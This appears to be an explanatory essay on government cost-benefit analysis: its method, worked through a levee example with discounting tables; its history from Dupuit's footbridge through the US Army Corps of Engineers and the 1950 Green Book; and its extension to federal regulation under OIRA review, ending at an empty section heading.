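# Cost-benefit analysis in government: its origins, its claim to objectivity, and whom it serves

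## What a cost-benefit analysis is

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for choosing between the options in a public decision. The analyst works out each option's good and bad effects on people, puts a money value on as many of them as possible, and recommends the option whose gains exceed its losses by the most. American writers often call it "benefit-cost analysis". Governments apply it to dams, roads and railways, and to regulations, such as limits on pollution, where most of the cost falls on private firms. Federal agencies in the United States have had to analyse their major policy decisions in this way for more than forty years, as the Harvard analyst Lisa Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). British departments use the Treasury's manual, *The Green Book*, whose current edition (2026) is mandatory for proposals that involve significant public spending.

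People have disputed cost-benefit analysis for as long as officials have relied on it. Its supporters argue that a government needs some way to quantify the differences between its options. But the numbers depend on subjective decisions about what to include and how to value it, according to *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service study of federal water projects. Any such analysis therefore raises two questions: in what sense is its result objective, and who gains from the decisions that went into it?

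### From options to predictions

Suppose a town beside a river that floods is deciding whether to build a levee, an earth bank along the river. The levee would cost $10 million to build now and would prevent $0.9 million of flood damage a year for 20 years.

The analyst starts by listing the options. The town could also widen the channel, move the most exposed houses or set up a flood warning system, and an analysis that looks only at the levee cannot show whether one of these would do better. The analyst then compares every option with a baseline, which is a forecast of what will happen if the government does none of them. The UK government calls this "business as usual" and requires officials to include it in the final comparison. If the town is growing, flood damage without a levee will grow too, so a baseline that assumes the town will stay as it is today will make the levee look worse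 than it should. The analyst leaves out money already spent, since no option can get it back.

The analyst then lists the project's effects. Besides the building cost and the damage avoided, a levee brings maintenance costs and disrupts the neighbourhood during construction. It may also dry out a wetland or send the water on to farms downstream. The harm to the farms is an externality, a loss to people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. Some large sums do not belong in the total. If the town taxes its residents to pay the builders, the tax transfers money but uses up nothing. The real cost is the labour, earth and machinery. British officials also may not count the extra trade in local shops that follows from the builders' wages, because almost any public spending has that effect and so it does not help them identify the best option.

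The analyst must also decide whose gains and losses count, which economists call standing. Under the British rule, all residents of the United Kingdom count, so a British town would have to consider the farmers downstream even though they live outside its boundary and pay none of its taxes.

The analyst can predict amounts for each year of the project's life only after this step. The $0.9 million is one such prediction. It is an average over many years. If a flood that would do $45 million of damage has a 1-in-50 chance of happening in any given year, the expected damage is $45 million × 0.02, or $0.9 million a year. Projects usually cost more, take longer and deliver less than their planners expected, so the UK government tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefit, by percentages based on the record of similar projects.

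### Putting effects into money

To monetise an effect is to state its value in money, whether or not anyone buys or sells it. Analysts usually start with market prices as a rough measure of opportunity cost, which is what the rest of society gives up when resources are used. Labour and earth that go into a levee, for example, cannot go into anything else.

Sometimes the market price is a poor measure of what something is worth. If one firm controls the local supply of cement, it can charge far more than the cement costs to make, and the difference is profit rather than payment for resources used. If a factory pays nothing for the smoke it puts out, the price of its goods is too low. A wetland or a quiet street has no market price. In such cases the analyst uses a shadow price, which is an estimate of what the thing is worth. Governments publish some shadow prices, such as the value for each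 tonne of carbon dioxide in the British supplementary guidance.

Most shadow prices for benefits are based on willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get a gain or avoid a loss. If a household would pay up to $400 a year to be rid of the risk of flooding, analysts treat that relief as worth $400 a year to the household. Willingness to accept is the least money the household would take to put up with the same risk. The two amounts can differ because income limits what people can pay but not what they may ask in compensation. A family of modest means might offer $400 to be rid of a risk and refuse $2,000 to bear it.

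Analysts estimate these amounts either by watching what people do or by asking them. They value green space by comparing the prices of houses near a park with those of similar houses further away, and value a free beach by the time visitors spend getting there and the fares they pay. They also use surveys to ask people what they would pay. The UK government considers survey answers often biased or inconsistent, and allows them only where there is no robust evidence from behaviour.

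Many analyses of major American regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some quantify no benefits, as Robinson pointed out in comments to the White House in 2023. Robinson could not tell how much of this was due to missing data and how much to lack of time, lack of skill or reluctance to undermine a policy the administration already favoured.

### Discounting and adding up

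The levee costs money now and pays it back over two decades. To compare amounts from different years, the analyst marks down each future amount by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, a dollar of benefit a year from now counts as 1/1.03 dollars today, or about 97 cents, and a dollar in year 20 counts as about 55 cents. The sum of all the marked-down benefits minus all the marked-down costs is the net present value:

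NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed from t = 0 to t = T

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the last year the analysis covers. If the figures exclude inflation, the rate must exclude it too.

For the levee, C₀ is $10 million, and B is $0.9 million in each year from 1 to 20. (The example leaves out maintenance, the wetland and the farms.) The result depends heavily on r:

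| Discount rate | Present value of damage avoided | Net present value | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $18.0 million | +$8.0 million | 1.80 |
| 2% | $14.7 million | +$4.7 million | 1.47 |
| 3% | $13.4 million | +$3.4 million | 1.34 |
| 7% | $9.5 million | −$0.5 million | 0.95 |

The town should build at a discount rate of 3% but not at 7%, even though the facts about the river are the same. Both rates come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies on how to analyse regulations. The Biden administration replaced them with a single rate of 2% in 2023, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that tracks changes at environmental agencies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the return of the 2003 version in *Unleashing Prosperity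 Through Deregulation* (2025). Low rates favour projects like levees and dams, which cost a great deal at the start and produce their benefits slowly.

A positive net present value means that the people who gain from the levee could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they ever do (economists call this the compensation test). Officials often prefer to quote the ratio in the last column, but that ratio depends on whether harms are counted as costs or subtracted from benefits, while the net figure does not. For example, a project might have $30 million of benefits, $10 million of building costs and $5 million of harm to a fishery. Counting the harm as a cost gives a ratio of 30 to 15, or 2. Subtracting it from the benefits gives 25 to 10, or 2.5. The net gain is $15 million either way. To prevent this inconsistency, Robinson recommends always counting the inputs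 a policy requires as costs and the resulting changes in welfare as benefits, with any offsetting effect on the same side as whatever it offsets.

The last step is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one assumption at a time to see how the total changes. The value of an assumption at which the recommendation flips is called its switching value. For the levee's discount rate, it is about 6.4%. At a rate of 7%, the levee would break even if it prevented about $944,000 of damage a year instead of $900,000, a difference well within the error of most flood forecasts. The time horizon matters as much. British officials use 60 years for infrastructure, and if the levee lasted that long and kept preventing the same damage each year, it would pass even at 7%, by about $2.6 million.

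Switching values also help the analyst consider effects that have no price. At 3% the levee is $3.4 million ahead, so losing the wetland would reverse the result only if the loss were worth more than that, which someone still has to judge.

### How it differs from similar methods

In a cost-effectiveness analysis, the government first sets a goal, such as protecting 500 houses against a flood of a given height, and the analyst finds the cheapest way to reach it. The analyst doesn't have to price the benefits, which is why the UK government prescribes this method where the main benefits have no money value. It is narrower than a cost-benefit analysis because it can't show whether the goal is worth its cost.

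In multi-criteria analysis, the analyst scores each option on several scales, such as flood safety, wildlife and cost, and keeps the scales separate, so that decision makers can see when an option is better for wildlife but worse for the budget. Some versions then combine the scores, using weights that the decision makers choose openly. British practice lies between this and the pure form of cost-benefit analysis. Officials calculate a net present value, but they present it in a table next to the effects they could not price, the risks, the cost to public funds and the distribution of gains and losses. They may not reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a threshold. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, was much closer to the pure form when the Congressional Research Service examined it in 2003. It rarely recommended a project with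 a ratio below 1.

A government budget covers only the state's own money. It would show the levee as $10 million of spending and leave out the cellars that stayed dry. A rule that makes factories fit filters costs the treasury almost nothing but may cost the factories a great deal. A firm's investment appraisal is also narrow. It uses the same discounting formula as a public analysis, but on behalf of one owner, whereas a public analysis has to combine the interests of many people who disagree. *Does Benefit-Cost Analysis Attempt the Impossible?*, a post on the law and politics website Law & Liberty, treats this difference as central to the method's difficulties.

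### What "objective" can mean

The UK government describes the purpose of its guidance as "objective and impartial advice". The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and argues that none reduces to another. Someone who calls a result objective in any of these senses is telling other people that they should trust it and accept it too. Three grounds for that trust matter most for cost-benefit analysis.

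Calling an analysis objective can mean that the analyst followed fixed rules that outsiders can check. Anyone who applies a 3% rate to the levee's figures will get $3.4 million, whether they want the levee or hate it, and if an official reports $6 million, an opponent can find the mistake. It can also mean that the analyst made no value judgments, and reported what the options would do without deciding what is good or fair. A third meaning is that the analysis is accurate, so the levee really will prevent about $0.9 million of damage a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats the last two as separate conceptions, which it calls freedom from normative commitments and faithfulness to facts.

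An analysis can have one of these qualities without the others. In 2003 the Corps of Engineers took its discount rate from a formula in a statute, and anyone could check its use. But the Congressional Research Service found that the Corps removed inflation from future benefits and then discounted them at a rate that still included inflation. This public and uniform procedure therefore adjusted for inflation twice and undervalued future benefits every time.

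Following rules can also make an analysis less accurate. Both the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 warn agencies that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". Robinson considers this one of the most important sentences in either version, and thinks good analysis requires professional judgment, which takes long training and practice. An engineer who has watched a river for thirty years may forecast its floods better than the official method does, but an outsider will have a hard time checking how the engineer did it.

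Value judgments can be present even when the rules are clear and the measurements are good. A rule that every analyst must use a 7% discount rate is easy to check, but it also determines how much a flood in twenty years matters compared with one next spring. Douglas considers it a failure of reasoning when an analyst lets a wish for the levee stand in for evidence about the river. But an analyst who judges that underestimating a flood is worse than overestimating one may legitimately set the forecast a little high. Douglas thinks the analyst should make that value judgment openly, because a hidden one still affects the result but nobody else can examine it.

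## How disputes over dams turned it into a rule of government

Governments claimed that their canals and bridges would bring more good than they cost long before anyone required them to prove it. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) traces such claims back to at least the seventeenth century. In 1844 a French engineer defined what would make such a claim true. American officials began writing detailed rules for checking these claims about a century later, largely because powerful opponents had started to attack their figures. They probably knew little of the French work, since its first full English translation appeared in 1952, two years after their own manual.

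### Dupuit's footbridge

Jules Dupuit was an engineer in the Ponts et Chaussées, the French state corps that built roads and bridges. In *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844), he argued that what people pay for a thing shows only the least it can be worth to them. Other engineers had put the utility of France's roads at 500 million francs a year because French society paid about that much to use them. Dupuit objected that if an improvement halved the cost of transport, this reasoning would make the roads half as useful, even though people could make all the same journeys and have 250 million francs left over.

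Dupuit proposed to measure what economists now call willingness to pay. His example is a footbridge, with invented figures. People cross it 2,080,000 times a year for nothing. Now suppose the government charges a toll and raises it one centime at a time. At one centime 330,000 crossings stop, so each of those must have been worth about a centime to the person making it. At two centimes another 294,000 stop, and those were worth about two centimes each. At 15 centimes the last 8,000 stop, and nobody is left. Dupuit multiplied each batch of lost crossings by the toll that ended them and added up the results:

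V = Σ p × n(p), summed from p = 1 to p = 15 centimes

Here n(p) is the number of crossings that stop when the toll reaches p. The total is 102,000 francs a year, from a bridge that earns nothing. Once there is a toll, part of that value goes to the toll collector, part stays with the people who still cross, and part disappears because other people stop crossing. Dupuit worked out the division for a toll of five centimes, and the other rows follow from his figures:

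| Toll | Crossings a year | Toll revenue (francs) | Surplus left to users (francs) | Value lost (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,080,000 | 0 | 102,000 | 0 |
| 5 centimes | 770,000 | 38,500 | 27,500 | 36,000 |
| 10 centimes | 160,000 | 16,000 | 3,500 | 82,500 |

The users' surplus is the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. Economists later named it consumers' surplus, and *Jules Dupuit et ses héritiers* (Bonnafous, 2026) credits Dupuit with inventing the idea. The bridge's takings understate its value. At a toll of five centimes it collects 38,500 francs but produces 66,000 francs of value, and with no toll it could produce 102,000. Dupuit didn't conclude that every bridge should be free, because somebody has to pay for the upkeep and the interest on the building cost. But if those came to more than 102,000 francs a year, the bridge was not worth building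 at any toll.

The same reasoning can also lower the estimate of a benefit. The engineer Navier had valued canals by multiplying the tonnage they carried by the saving per ton over road transport. Dupuit imagined a town that buys 10,000 tons of stone a year at 20 francs a ton. A canal then gives it access to a distant quarry where stone is easy to extract, the price falls to 15 francs, and the town buys 30,000 tons. Hauling that stone by road would have cost 87 francs a ton more than the canal does, so Navier's method values the canal at 2,610,000 francs a year. But nobody would have hauled it by road. The original 10,000 tons are 5 francs cheaper, which is a gain of 50,000 francs. The people who buy the other 20,000 tons did not want stone at 20 francs, so they gain at most 5 francs a ton and usually less. By Dupuit's figures, they gain 46,000 francs in total. The canal is then worth 96,000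 francs a year, about one twenty-seventh of what Navier's method gives.

Dupuit admitted that nobody knew how many crossings each toll would prevent, and he doubted that anybody ever would, because the number depends on people's changing wishes. He thought a rough range was often enough. An engineer who knows only that a canal is worth less than six million francs can still reject it if it would cost more than that. He also saw that the calculation counts a person's wish only if that person can pay for it. He could not say whether a rich man who would give a million francs for a kilogram of bread was hungrier than a poor man who would risk his life for it, but only the rich man's hunger would count. And he left out gains that one citizen made at another's expense, although he thought the state should take them very seriously.

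### The Corps and the Flood Control Act

In the United States, cost-benefit analysis developed among army engineers, who for decades largely checked their own work. In 1902 Congress created the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors, which had to consider how a project's cost compared with the commerce it would serve. The National Research Council's *Review Procedures for Water Resources Project Planning* (2002) reports that the Board reviewed most of the Army Corps of Engineers' planning studies until 1992, and that all of its members were on the Corps' own staff.

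The Corps began to standardise its more routine estimates in the 1920s. In 1927 Congress ordered it to study every major river basin in the country for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control. Over the next decade it produced many surveys, known as "308 reports" after the number of the congressional document behind them. The National Research Council, in *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), thinks the Corps used the partial estimates of cost and benefit in these surveys to keep control of a fast-growing programme. In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded an area where nearly a million people lived. Larry Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, written for the campaign group The Corner House, argues that the memory of the flood sustained support for big federal water projects into the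 1930s, when mass unemployment gave politicians another reason to build.

Congress then made the comparison a legal condition in the Flood Control Act of 1936. The act declared that the federal government should take part in flood-control work if the "benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs, and if the lack of flood control was harming people's "lives and social security". The wording is now in the US Code, under *Navigation and Navigable Waters*. "To whomsoever" let the Corps count a gain to anyone, including landowners who paid nothing towards the work. "Social security" presumably meant the safety of people's homes and livelihoods rather than the pension scheme that Congress had set up the year before.

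Because Congress joined the clauses with "and", a project had to meet both. The clause about costs is much easier to turn into a number, and officials made it their working test. The Corps had to find a ratio of benefits to costs above 1 before Congress could authorise a project. White House budget staff have since added their own test. *Enhancing Benefits Evaluation for Water Resources Projects* (Ehrenwerth, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that these staff look for a ratio of at least 1 when they review a Corps proposal, and at least 2.5, at a 7% discount rate, when they consider an authorised project for the president's budget.

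Members of Congress could also use the test to put off a colleague who wanted a dam for his district. The Corps would have to analyse the dam first, which took time and sometimes ended the proposal. Porter has called the Act a heroic attempt by Congress to control its own bad habits. But Congress left open how to measure a benefit, and section 2 of the *Flood Control Act, 1936* divided the work between the Corps, which dealt with the rivers, and the Department of Agriculture, which dealt with the land that drained into them.

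### Why the Corps needed rules

In *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argues that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps' figures because they trusted the Corps, so there was little need for a standard method.

That changed around 1940. Electricity companies objected to federal dams that generated power, and railways objected to federal waterways that carried freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which until then had been friendly meetings between the Corps and members who wanted projects for their districts. The companies made the Corps explain how it had drawn its samples and forecast the traffic on a new waterway, how much shippers would save, and which interest rate it had assumed. The electricity companies complained that it had ignored how demand for power varies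 over the day. The companies won few of these fights, but engineers who had to answer such questions in public could no longer defend their figures by appealing to their own judgment.

The conflicts between agencies did more damage. Porter's main example is the Kings River in California, where the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states, both wanted to build a large dam. Farmers cared which agency won such contests because the law required them to repay the cost of the Bureau's irrigation works. In a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, one interviewee recalled that local water users wanted the Corps to build so they would not have to pay for the water.

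A presidential directive set a seemingly neutral test for choosing the builder, which was to compare the dam's flood-control benefits with its irrigation benefits. But each agency measured benefits by its own method, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade.

Lohmann gives figures that suggest how much discretion the Corps' method left it. In 1945 Congress pressed the Corps to justify a Maryland dam that the Corps had already rejected. Within a few days the Corps had raised the ratio of benefits to costs from 0.37 to 1.5 by adding sums for better water supply, less pollution and extra power downstream. In the same decade it declared projects in Michigan, Alaska and Pennsylvania justified despite ratios between 0.53 and 0.82, citing the welfare of the communities or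 the future development of the region. The Bureau was at least as inventive, and would credit an irrigation dam with the bread that bakers might make from the wheat. These cases make it clear that a threshold constrains an agency very little if the agency also decides what to count. But Lohmann is a critic of the method and the cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often agencies justified projects this way.

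Porter thinks written rules were the solution to the disputes over dams. He uses "objectivity" to mean following fixed rules, and he stresses that officials have to give up some personal judgment to win the trust of strangers. He compares this to income tax, where the authorities write ever longer rulebooks instead of asking citizens to contribute their fair share or letting expert accountants decide what each person owes. The experts might do better than the tax code, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

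On this view, strict rules are a sign of weakness. An elite profession can ask the public to trust its discretion, whereas cost-benefit analysts hold power only on the understanding that they don't use their own discretion. Porter also rejects the idea that officials turned to numbers because they admired physics. He told Adam Florin, in *the greatest number*, that quantitative methods developed within various institutions and never simply by imitating science. At the Corps, engineers were doing the calculations before economists joined in, as he notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007).

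### The 1950 Green Book

The agencies tried to settle their differences by negotiation. In 1946 the Corps, the Federal Power Commission and the departments of Agriculture, Interior and Commerce formed a joint committee on river basins, and a subcommittee looked for principles that all of them could accept. Maynard Hufschmidt, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a history of the method's use in American water planning, says that the subcommittee's part-time staff came from the agencies and that it brought in no academic economists. Its intellectual leader was Mark Regan of the Department of Agriculture. In May 1950 the subcommittee issued *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, soon known as the Green Book.

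The subcommittee proposed common ways to value irrigation, flood control, navigation, electric power and the treatment of watersheds, and said a little about recreation and wildlife. For convenience it took the market price of a resource as its opportunity cost. Its most controversial proposal was about secondary benefits, the extra local business that a project brings. The Bureau of Reclamation added these to the value of the irrigation. The subcommittee wanted to count them only where the nation as a whole gained, since a shop that opens beside a new reservoir may just be taking customers from one elsewhere. Dupuit had made a similar point a century earlier about canals that changed the price of firewood, where the sellers lost what the buyers gained.

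Unlike Dupuit, the subcommittee's economists thought of benefits as additions to national income, meaning the money that firms and the owners of land and other resources would receive (Banzhaf, 2023, *Distribution and Disputation*). If they had applied that idea strictly to the footbridge with a five-centime toll, they would have counted the 38,500 francs of toll revenue and missed the 27,500 francs of surplus. They would have had no revenue to count if the bridge had been free.

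Banzhaf gives two reasons for this. Economists still tended to define their subject as the study of material welfare, which excluded the pleasure of visiting a wild river. The second reason was a concern for objectivity. During a dispute over a proposed dam at Echo Park, on the Colorado–Utah border, an economist at the National Park Service recommended measuring what visitors spent, because he thought nobody could measure their enjoyment objectively. Banzhaf concludes that people sometimes choose what to measure because they can measure it objectively, and that this choice is not neutral. His point also applies to the 1950 Green Book as a whole. Analysts can agree on the value of a wheat crop far more easily than on the value of a canyon, so a method that gives priority to agreement will tend to favour the crop.

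None of the agencies formally adopted the 1950 Green Book. The head of the Bureau of Reclamation asked three economists, led by John Maurice Clark of Columbia University, to advise on secondary benefits. In 1952 they mostly took the subcommittee's side. They thought such benefits were hard to measure and often small, and wanted the Bureau to show one ratio without them and another with them. But they did not tell the Bureau to stop counting them, and the argument continued.

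Clark and his colleagues also had a more general complaint. They accepted that a democracy has to rely on technicians for questions that other people can't follow, but they wanted those technicians to use a well-tested method. In a passage Banzhaf quotes, they called the specialists' disagreements "evidence that they do not possess an authenticated technique". This is a more serious charge than bias. Engineers who disagree about how much water a river carries can measure it, but the Corps and the Bureau disagreed about what a benefit was, which they couldn't settle by studying the river.

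The president's Bureau of the Budget then issued its own rules, Circular A-47, on the last day of 1952. They severely restricted secondary benefits, tied the discount rate to the interest on long-term government bonds and set a 50-year time horizon. By 1960 officials were working with three sets of standards: a lightly revised Green Book, the circular, and each agency's own practices. The water agencies didn't agree on a single set until 1962, when President Kennedy approved a new one.

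### How much distrust explains

Porter's account fits most of the timing. The economic theory was available well before the disputes began. In 1935, Clark had written a study for the government's National Planning Board that recommended willingness to pay as the basic standard and discussed externalities and the value of preventing illness and death. Fifteen years later, the government's manual was still based on national income. The agencies sought a common method when their figures came under attack, and the quality of the theory seems to have had little influence on that decision.

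Some of this history doesn't fit the picture of cost-benefit analysis as a shield for the Corps. Hufschmidt records that another group of agency officials was already developing criteria for ranking water projects in 1937, before the worst of the conflict, and continued until Congress abolished its parent body in 1943. This looks like ordinary administration, since the government had more proposals than money and needed some way to compare them. Later, the Bureau of the Budget wrote Circular A-47 to restrain spending, and the water agencies and their friends in Congress resented it. Porter does give the Bureau a part in the story, but a weak agency that adopts rules to protect itself is in a different position from one whose superiors impose rules on it, and both happened in the United States.

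France tests the idea that secure experts can do without rules. By the end of the eighteenth century, French state engineers were presenting themselves as impartial judges of the public interest, according to *The engineer as judge*, a history of their methods. Lohmann also thinks that politicians and rival agencies had less chance to challenge such experts' personal judgment in France and Britain than in the United States. Dupuit's quarrel with Navier partly supports this. Dupuit believed that Navier's method could overstate the value of a canal 27 times over, a much bigger gap than that between 0.37 and 1.5 in Maryland. He said so in the engineers' own journal, which had published Navier's article twelve years earlier. Disagreement among experts evidently doesn't produce a binding rulebook by itself. It helped to produce one in Washington because outsiders with money at stake could use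 it against the experts. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so it's hard to tell whether the French engineers' prestige protected their judgment or whether they just had fewer rivals.

Distrust explains much less about why the rules took the form they did. Suspicious opponents want something they can check, and other arrangements could have provided that. In 1949 the Corps and Congress rejected a proposed interagency "Board of Impartial Analysis". A fixed share of the budget for every state would have been easier to check than any forecast of flood damage. The comparison of benefits with costs was already in the 1936 Act, and the preference for national income reflected what economists of the time thought economics was about.

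Porter's partial answer is that the agencies turned to economic principles when bargaining failed. But those principles then changed. Academic economists took up the subject in the 1950s, published three major books on water projects in 1958 alone, and worked out how to treat consumers' surplus. In 1964 federal water officials recognised willingness to pay as the theoretical basis for valuing recreation, 120 years after Dupuit had proposed it for bridges. Congress and the agencies had not become noticeably more trusting in the meantime, so the change must have come mainly from the economists.

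## How it spread from dams to all federal regulation

Until the 1970s, the American government used cost-benefit analysis mainly to decide how to spend its own money. Presidents then extended it to regulations, which make firms and households spend theirs. Economists and political scientists had already argued for years about which goals the analysis should serve, and the same argument later recurred over regulations.

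### One goal or several

The 1950 Green Book and the budget rules that followed it treated growth in national income as the main benefit of a dam. Economists called this goal efficiency because it concerns the total gain, regardless of who receives it. Arthur Maass, a Harvard political scientist, thought officials had no right to make it the only goal. In a 1966 article, quoted in EconoSpeak's *There is no such thing as a secondary benefit* (2014), he argued that the word "benefit" "has no meaning by itself, but only in association with an objective". If Congress builds a dam partly to help poor farmers, calling their extra income a "secondary" benefit treats one of the reasons for building the dam as less important. Maass also complained that the Bureau of the Budget had set the single goal in its 1952 circular without asking Congress to review it.

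Maass wanted elected officials to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, and analysts to design projects accordingly. Suppose one design for an irrigation dam would add $12 million to national income, including $2 million for poor farmers in the valley, while a second would add $10 million, including $5 million for the farmers. The first design is better on efficiency alone. The second costs the nation $2 million and brings the farmers an extra $3 million, so it is better if Congress would give up at least 67 cents of national income to get another dollar to them. An analyst can calculate that figure but can't determine whether Congress should accept the trade-off.

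Opponents, including the economists Robert Haveman and Myrick Freeman, defended national efficiency as the test. If Congress wanted to help poor farmers, it could probably do so more cheaply by sending them money than by building a worse dam. An agency that could add regional growth or social welfare to its totals could justify almost anything, as the Corps had done in the 1940s with projects whose benefit-cost ratios were well below 1. Maass's scheme would have prevented this only if Congress had stated in advance how much of one goal it would give up for another, and Congress never set a general rate for water projects.

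Banzhaf (2009), in *Objective or Multi-Objective?*, traces the dispute to two views of the economist's job, one that economists should only supply facts to the people with authority to decide, and the other that they may make value judgments themselves. Maass's proposal fits the first view, since his analysts would take their goals from Congress. Whoever chooses a single goal has decided that the other goals count for nothing in the total, even though a single goal looks more neutral because it leaves the analyst no weights to choose. Banzhaf also thinks the two sides, who all worked in one small field, profoundly misunderstood each other.

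In 1965 Congress created the Water Resources Council, made up of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, to set planning rules for all the water agencies. A task force of the Council proposed four goals: national economic development, environmental quality, regional development and social well-being. White House budget officials resisted, and the standards that President Nixon approved in 1973 kept only the first two as equal objectives. Planners could report the other effects in separate accounts. They had to draw up one plan that put the national economy first and another that put the environment first, so that decision makers could see the trade-offs between them.

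The Reagan administration replaced these standards in 1983 with guidelines that had one federal objective, national economic development "consistent with protecting the Nation's environment". An agency normally had to recommend the plan with the largest net gain to the national economy, and the account of that gain was the only one it had to prepare. The standards changed because the new administration preferred a single goal, although neither side had won the academic argument.

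### From the Pentagon to the regulators

Economic analysis also reached civilian agencies through the Defense Department. Robert McNamara became its secretary in 1961 and brought in economists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. The armed services had drawn up separate budgets, sorted by items such as pay and construction, which made it hard to see that the navy's missile submarines and the air force's bombers were competing ways to deter a Soviet attack. McNamara's staff regrouped the spending into programmes by purpose, projected the costs several years ahead and compared what each weapon would contribute per dollar. Most of this was cost-effectiveness analysis, which did not put a monetary value on deterrence itself.

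In August 1965 President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt the same system, known as programme budgeting. Many struggled with it because they had few trained analysts, their programmes often served several purposes, and Congress still voted money in the old categories. Nixon's budget office dropped the requirement in 1971, but many departments kept their new planning offices and economists, and the White House continued to ask agencies to defend their plans with analysis.

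In the early 1970s the government set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Their rules cost industry far more than the agencies spent. Nixon's staff began sending draft environmental rules to other departments for comment in 1971. In 1974 President Ford required agencies to assess the effect of major rules on inflation. In 1978 President Carter told them to analyse the alternatives to any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, though he did not require them to show that benefits exceeded costs.

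The economic reasoning applies to rules as easily as to dams, since a factory's filter uses up steel and labour no matter who pays for it. The politics were different, because rejecting a dam on cost-benefit grounds saves taxpayers money and leaves the river as it is, while rejecting a limit on smoke saves the factory money and leaves people downwind breathing the smoke. Industries that had to pay for the new rules therefore had a strong reason to want the test, and environmental groups began to fear it.

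Environmental groups also changed their views on discounting. Banzhaf recalls, in a passage that a reader posted under the EconoSpeak article, that the Sierra Club and others once pressed for high discount rates to stop dams. Today environmentalists want low rates, because the benefits of cleaner power plants, like those of dams, come slowly.

Some of the resistance was a matter of principle. A farmer who wants a levee is asking for public money, while someone who wants a factory to stop polluting the air is asking not to be harmed. Whether the second request should also have to pass a cost-benefit test depends on who has a right to the air, which the analysis can't settle.

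### From "outweigh" to "justify"

President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291 on 17 February 1981, four weeks after he took office. He told agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, to choose the objectives that would maximise net benefits, and to reach each objective at the least net cost. Agencies had to write a regulatory impact analysis for each major rule and send their drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which Congress had created two months earlier mainly to reduce federal paperwork.

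President Clinton replaced the order in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which required an agency to make a "reasoned determination" that the benefits of a rule "justify" its costs. The old order had required benefits to "outweigh" costs, which suggests a comparison of two totals, and a rule with $100 million of costs and $80 million of measured benefits seems to fail that test. Under the new wording, an official could decide that clearer air over a national park makes up for the $20 million difference.

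The change was smaller than it looks. Reagan had also asked agencies to describe the benefits they couldn't price, so an official could already argue that these made the total benefits greater than the costs. And Clinton kept the instruction to maximise net benefits, although he included "distributive impacts" and "equity" among them. This is awkward, since nobody can add a gain in fairness to a loss in dollars without first deciding how much the fairness is worth. President Obama repeated the word "justify" in Executive Order 13563 in 2011.

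Clinton changed the review procedure more than the cost-benefit test. Under Reagan and the first President Bush, OIRA reviewed more than 2,000 rules a year, and members of Congress accused it of delaying some of them in secret. Clinton limited review to "significant" rules, which cut the number to about 600 a year. He also added deadlines and disclosure requirements.

### How OIRA reviews a rule

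Clinton's procedure is still in use. An agency first tells OIRA which rules it is planning and which it considers significant, and OIRA can classify others as significant. For each significant rule, the agency then sends OIRA a draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits.

If the rule is "economically significant", the agency must also analyse the main alternatives and quantify the effects where it can. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines such a rule as one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harms areas such as jobs, public health or the environment. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in 2025.

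EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) is a recent example, written for a proposal to relax emission standards for some oil and gas well sites. The EPA describes the baseline and the state of the industry, estimates compliance costs, emissions, health effects and effects on energy markets and jobs, and then compares costs with benefits. One summary table gives the projected gain in economic surplus from 2027 to 2050 in dollars, and the next gives the projected increase in emissions over the same years.

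OIRA's staff read the draft and circulate it to other departments and White House offices. Outsiders can ask to meet the staff during the review. In August 2026, for example, OIRA received a proposed rule on fees for foreign students' work training. The Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* page for the rule has a link for requesting a meeting.

OIRA has 90 days to review a draft, which its parent, the Office of Management and Budget, can extend once by up to 30 days. The agency's head can also ask for more time, and agencies sometimes do so because OIRA wants them to. OIRA then clears the draft, with or without changes, or returns it with a written explanation. The agency can also withdraw it. If the two sides can't agree, the president or vice president decides.

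The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments. It revises the rule and sends the final version through OIRA again. After publication, it must identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. Because an agency normally can't publish a rule until OIRA has finished, a staff of a few dozen people can hold up the work of a whole department. Some critics say industry benefits most from this power.

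### What the statutes allow

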